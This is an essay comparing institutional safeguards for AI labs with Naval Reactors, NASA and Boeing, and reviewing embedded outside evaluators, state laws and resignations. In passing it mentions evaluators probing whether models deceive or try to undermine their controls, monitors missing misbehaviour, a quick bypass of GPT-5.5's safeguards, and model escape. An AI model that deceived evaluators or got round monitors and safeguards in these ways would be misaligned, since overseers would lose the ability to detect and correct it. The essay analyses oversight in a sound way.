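Boards and trusts rule on a few large questions, but safety priorities drift mostly through small decisions, such as whether to grant a request for chips, shorten a test, or pass a concern on to leadership. Five other oversight designs address these daily decisions more directly.

| Design | Step of the drift it blocks | How it can fail |
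|---|---|---|
| Protected budget | Product teams take the safety team's chips or staff when demand rises | Executives borrow from the budget, or widen what counts as safety |
| Safety officer who can stop work | Managers go ahead because the schedule says so | The officer's superior overrules or replaces the officer |
| Separate reporting line | Managers filter out bad news on its way up | Safety staff still depend on those managers for money or promotion |
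| Outside assessors | Practice moves away from the written policy unseen | The lab decides what they see and publish |
| Legal duties | The lab quietly drops a promise that has become expensive | The law covers only what the lab chose to promise |

OpenAI's Superalignment pledge promised a protected budget, but nobody outside management could enforce it. The other designs have been used for longer in industries where mistakes can kill people, with very different results at the American nuclear navy, NASA and Boeing.

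### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is the US government programme that designs the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers and supervises them until disposal. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, built it up from the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, so if an admiral pressed him to cut corners, he could refuse as a civilian official.

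When Rickover retired, President Reagan preserved the arrangement in Executive Order 12344, and Congress later made it permanent. The director serves for eight years, far longer than most admirals stay in a job, and answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The director is responsible for reactor design, safety standards and crew training, and has a say in crew assignments. Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself. The programme keeps its own representatives at shipyards, who report to headquarters rather than to the yard's managers.

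The Navy counts thousands of reactor-years (the operating years of all its reactors added together) without a reactor accident. Two of its nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, but investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either. In the loss of USS *Thresher* in 1963, however, a cautious rule that protected the reactor may have made it harder to save the ship. Navy investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and that the reactor then shut down, which left the crew without the power to drive the submarine to the surface. The Navy afterwards shortened the procedure for restarting a reactor.

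A long term in office also protects an official who behaves badly. In 1985 the secretary of the Navy censured Rickover for accepting gifts from a submarine builder. Control over training did not prevent cheating. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors from a reactor training site in South Carolina after discovering that people there had shared exam answers for years.

Naval Reactors doesn't fully separate safety from production, since its director has to deliver working reactors on time as well as keep them safe. This arrangement protects safety because the director will probably still be in charge when a shortcut causes trouble, and can't blame another department for it. At OpenAI, by comparison, the last head of the Preparedness team had held the job for about five months when the company reorganised the team.

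### NASA after *Columbia*

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come loose on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to treat foam loss as a repair job between flights, which is the normalisation of deviance Vaughan had described after *Challenger*.

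While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. In effect, the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the images that might have proved it. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and investigators found that they were largely silent in key meetings. Managers had also received a screensaver that counted down to a February 2004 space station deadline.

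The board recommended an independent technical authority modeled on Naval Reactors. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide whether to waive any of them for a flight. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would then need permission from someone who gained nothing from the launch.

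NASA set up an independent safety authority under its chief engineer in early 2005. About a year later, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it handed much of the authority's work to the engineering departments of its field centres. These departments were still separate from the shuttle programme and knew the hardware well, but they were closer to the people who wanted to launch the shuttle.

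The new system was tested in June 2006, at the readiness review for the shuttle *Discovery*. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that a delay would crowd the remaining flights together before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010 and increase schedule pressure. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station until they were rescued. *Discovery* launched on 4 July and returned safely.

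The objectors were overruled in 2006, but the administrator heard the objection from the people responsible for making it, answered it, and made the decision under his own name. In 1986, the Thiokol engineers' objection had never reached the top of NASA. By 2006, NASA was structured so that someone with authority would listen to objections, though that person could still disagree with them.

### Boeing's delegated certification

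The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has too few engineers to check every part of a new plane. It therefore lets some of a manufacturer's employees examine their own company's work on the FAA's behalf while the company continues to pay them.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry. Barkett and colleagues describe how the company responded to a new Airbus plane by modifying the existing 737, which was quicker than designing a new one and could spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software to compensate. As development went on, Boeing gave the software more power over the plane, and someone judged each change acceptable. Two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

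In September 2020, a committee of the House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to react when the software switched on by mistake. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react in four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. FAA engineers also raised concerns, and the agency's managers overruled them.

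The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain the failure. But the FAA relied on people whose careers depended on Boeing to pass on bad news about the company's most important product. Although a separate reporting line formally existed, the information stayed inside the company.

The FAA still had the legal power to directly limit how fast Boeing grew, and later used it. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production of the plane at 38 a month and kept the cap until October 2025. No assessor of an AI lab can directly limit how fast the lab grows.

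### Which conditions carry over to an AI lab

An AI lab could copy some of Naval Reactors' features right away. It could appoint a head of safety to an eight-year term, or have that person answer both to the chief executive and to Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. It could also fund the safety staff centrally, as investigators recommended for NASA, so that they don't depend on a product team's goodwill.

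An AI lab could copy NASA's technical authority more easily than the standards behind it. That authority could refuse a waiver because NASA had written down what the shuttle was supposed to withstand. Ajeya Cotra, who works on outside investigations at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. The labs' claims about this are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. A safety officer who objects to a release will therefore often have only their own judgement to offer, and the chief executive can simply disagree.

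A lab can still set rules for handling safety objections even when its staff disagree about how dangerous a model is. Barkett and colleagues recommend that staff document objections formally, that managers reply in writing, and that objections go up through a channel that bypasses the managers under pressure to ship. Had OpenAI followed these rules in April 2025, managers would have owed a written reply to the testers who found the GPT-4o update slightly off.

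A safety office may also struggle to keep up with the pace of new models. A submarine reactor stays in service for decades, but a lab may have a new model ready every few weeks. Suppose each review takes six weeks and the lab produces a model every four. The year's 13 models would need 78 weeks of review, more than one team can do. The lab would have to add reviewers, release fewer models or shorten the reviews, and shortening them has no immediate downside for the lab. An officer with the power to stop work also needs a budget that grows with the number of models.

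Independent experts are also scarce. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate frontier models largely by building them, so most of the experts work for the labs. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing. AI labs have recently tried to ease the shortage by bringing in outsiders.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. The following month Anthropic announced that it had started with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks, company equipment and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR can publish its findings. Anthropic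 can't veto them, but it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides which passages fall into those categories.

These terms are an improvement on the older agreement under which METR published a review on 20 October. That agreement allowed Anthropic to block the whole document, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose at the start of the review, but Anthropic removed nothing from it.

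METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risk that its models could automate research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence that had appeared since the report. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

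Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the first study with deep access, which came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and test results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

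Readers had to take much of this on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern if AI is advancing too fast, but a company protecting a commercial lead would give the same explanation. Cotra's standard is that outside scientists should be able to read a report and form their own view, and they couldn't do that on the central question here.

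METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it had written privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI accelerating AI research, though it may have been about to do so anyway.

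*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says evaluators need independence, and mentions shareholdings and financial or operational dependence. METR takes no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work.

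Gyges is right about the limits of outside evaluators' authority. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a lab, unlike a bank, can remove the people supervising it. METR's reports are still evidence against the stronger claim that a friendly evaluator will find nothing. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic twice in one year and kept its access.

### OpenAI's four assessors

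Sam Altman similarly promised employee-like access on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research has the largest role that anyone has described in detail. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

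METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

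Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and that OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because the public will learn least about the models involved in the worst known incident, the Hugging Face attack. Apollo argued in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack because it happened much earlier in development.

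Transluce's complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. This is close to a separate reporting line, because information from inside the company reaches people with power over the company without passing through the managers who want to launch. Outsiders will have trouble telling whether the committee acts on the findings.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried engineer is unlikely to speak freely. OpenAI replied that no standards for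 such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### When both teams depend on the lab's records

Outside assessors add less protection if they see only what the lab's own team sees. Suppose, in an invented case, that each team misses one serious fault in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault in 4% of cases. But suppose half of each team's misses happen because the evidence is in records that neither team has opened. Both then fail together in 10% of cases. In the remaining 90%, each team misses about 11% of faults, so the chance that both miss a fault is

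0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11² ≈ 0.11

The outside team is as skilled as before, but a fault now gets past both teams almost three times as often. Access to internal messages and to employees the lab did not select therefore matters so much, even if most of what the outside team learns from them is dull.

Outside testing is also a limited check when the testers have no authority over a model's release. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and within six hours its experts found a general way to bypass them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model. OpenAI had no obligation to wait for a second test. The institute's discovery probably made the model safer, and the fix may have worked.

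### What three state laws make binding

California, New York and Illinois have turned some of the labs' voluntary promises into duties.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
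| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates and duties for California and New York. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audit requirement in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and calls it the first of its kind in any state. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

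California's law addresses drift most directly. A large developer can be fined for not following its own published framework, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab therefore breaks the law if it quietly cuts its testing below what its framework promises, or if it deletes a promise from the framework without explanation, as Google did with its AI principles. But it can still weaken a promise openly and give a reason, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. The law may even encourage labs to write vaguer frameworks, because a framework with fewer specific promises is harder to violate.

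The fines are small for a company the size of OpenAI. New York can fine a lab up to $1 million for a first violation, which OpenAI earned about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A lab probably has more to fear from the publicity, or from lawsuits in which investors or injured people use an official finding against it.

The Illinois audits could matter more because the law requires them, whereas a lab can end METR's access. But if the labs choose and pay the auditors, they could recreate Boeing's arrangement, with more distance between the parties. Barkett and colleagues would prefer assessors who don't depend on the developer for money or access. They point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of the FAA and the airlines and publishes its findings in full. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments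 could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Insurers are another possible outside check. Trout argues that they can make companies more careful by inspecting them, charging more for risky conduct and refusing cover. For AI catastrophes, he thinks this would probably need a law requiring the major developers to buy insurance, ideally from a single specialised insurer they jointly own.

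The duties in the table make it harder for a lab to let its safety priorities drift in secret, but the lab still decides whether to release a model. None of the duties requires it to get a state's permission first.

### Resigning and warning the public

Employees can act as a check when formal checks fail. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to the risk. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

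That same month, Amodei and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators. Coxon shouldn't get the credit for this, because details of the Hugging Face attack had just become public and were alarming enough on their own. But a resignation can show outsiders that someone who has seen the evidence is worried and has given up a job to say so.

In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). One objection is that a lab will become less cautious if its most cautious people leave. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes a similar problem with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though customers could switch to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, which removed the people most likely to complain, and the government covered the railways'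 losses. An AI lab with plenty of investors could likewise lose the safety researchers most likely to object, and face little pressure to change.

OpenAI's history partly supports the objection, since the company dissolved its Superalignment team after the team's leaders left. But Jan Leike, one of those leaders, complained publicly when he resigned that the team had struggled to get computing power, and senators later asked OpenAI about its pledge to dedicate computing power to safety research.

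Threatening to leave can be more powerful than leaving, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. Nearly the whole staff wanted Altman back, they had one specific demand, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Safety researchers can usually find jobs elsewhere, but they lack the numbers and the single demand. A few dozen of them could still get a result if they threatened to quit over a particular release and the lab could not run its safety tests without them. They can no longer make that threat once they have resigned one at a time over several months for different reasons.

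People who leave also have to be free to speak. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, and the company released former staff from the promise. California's law now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, so a researcher there may be able to report a danger without first quitting and losing their salary and access to evidence.
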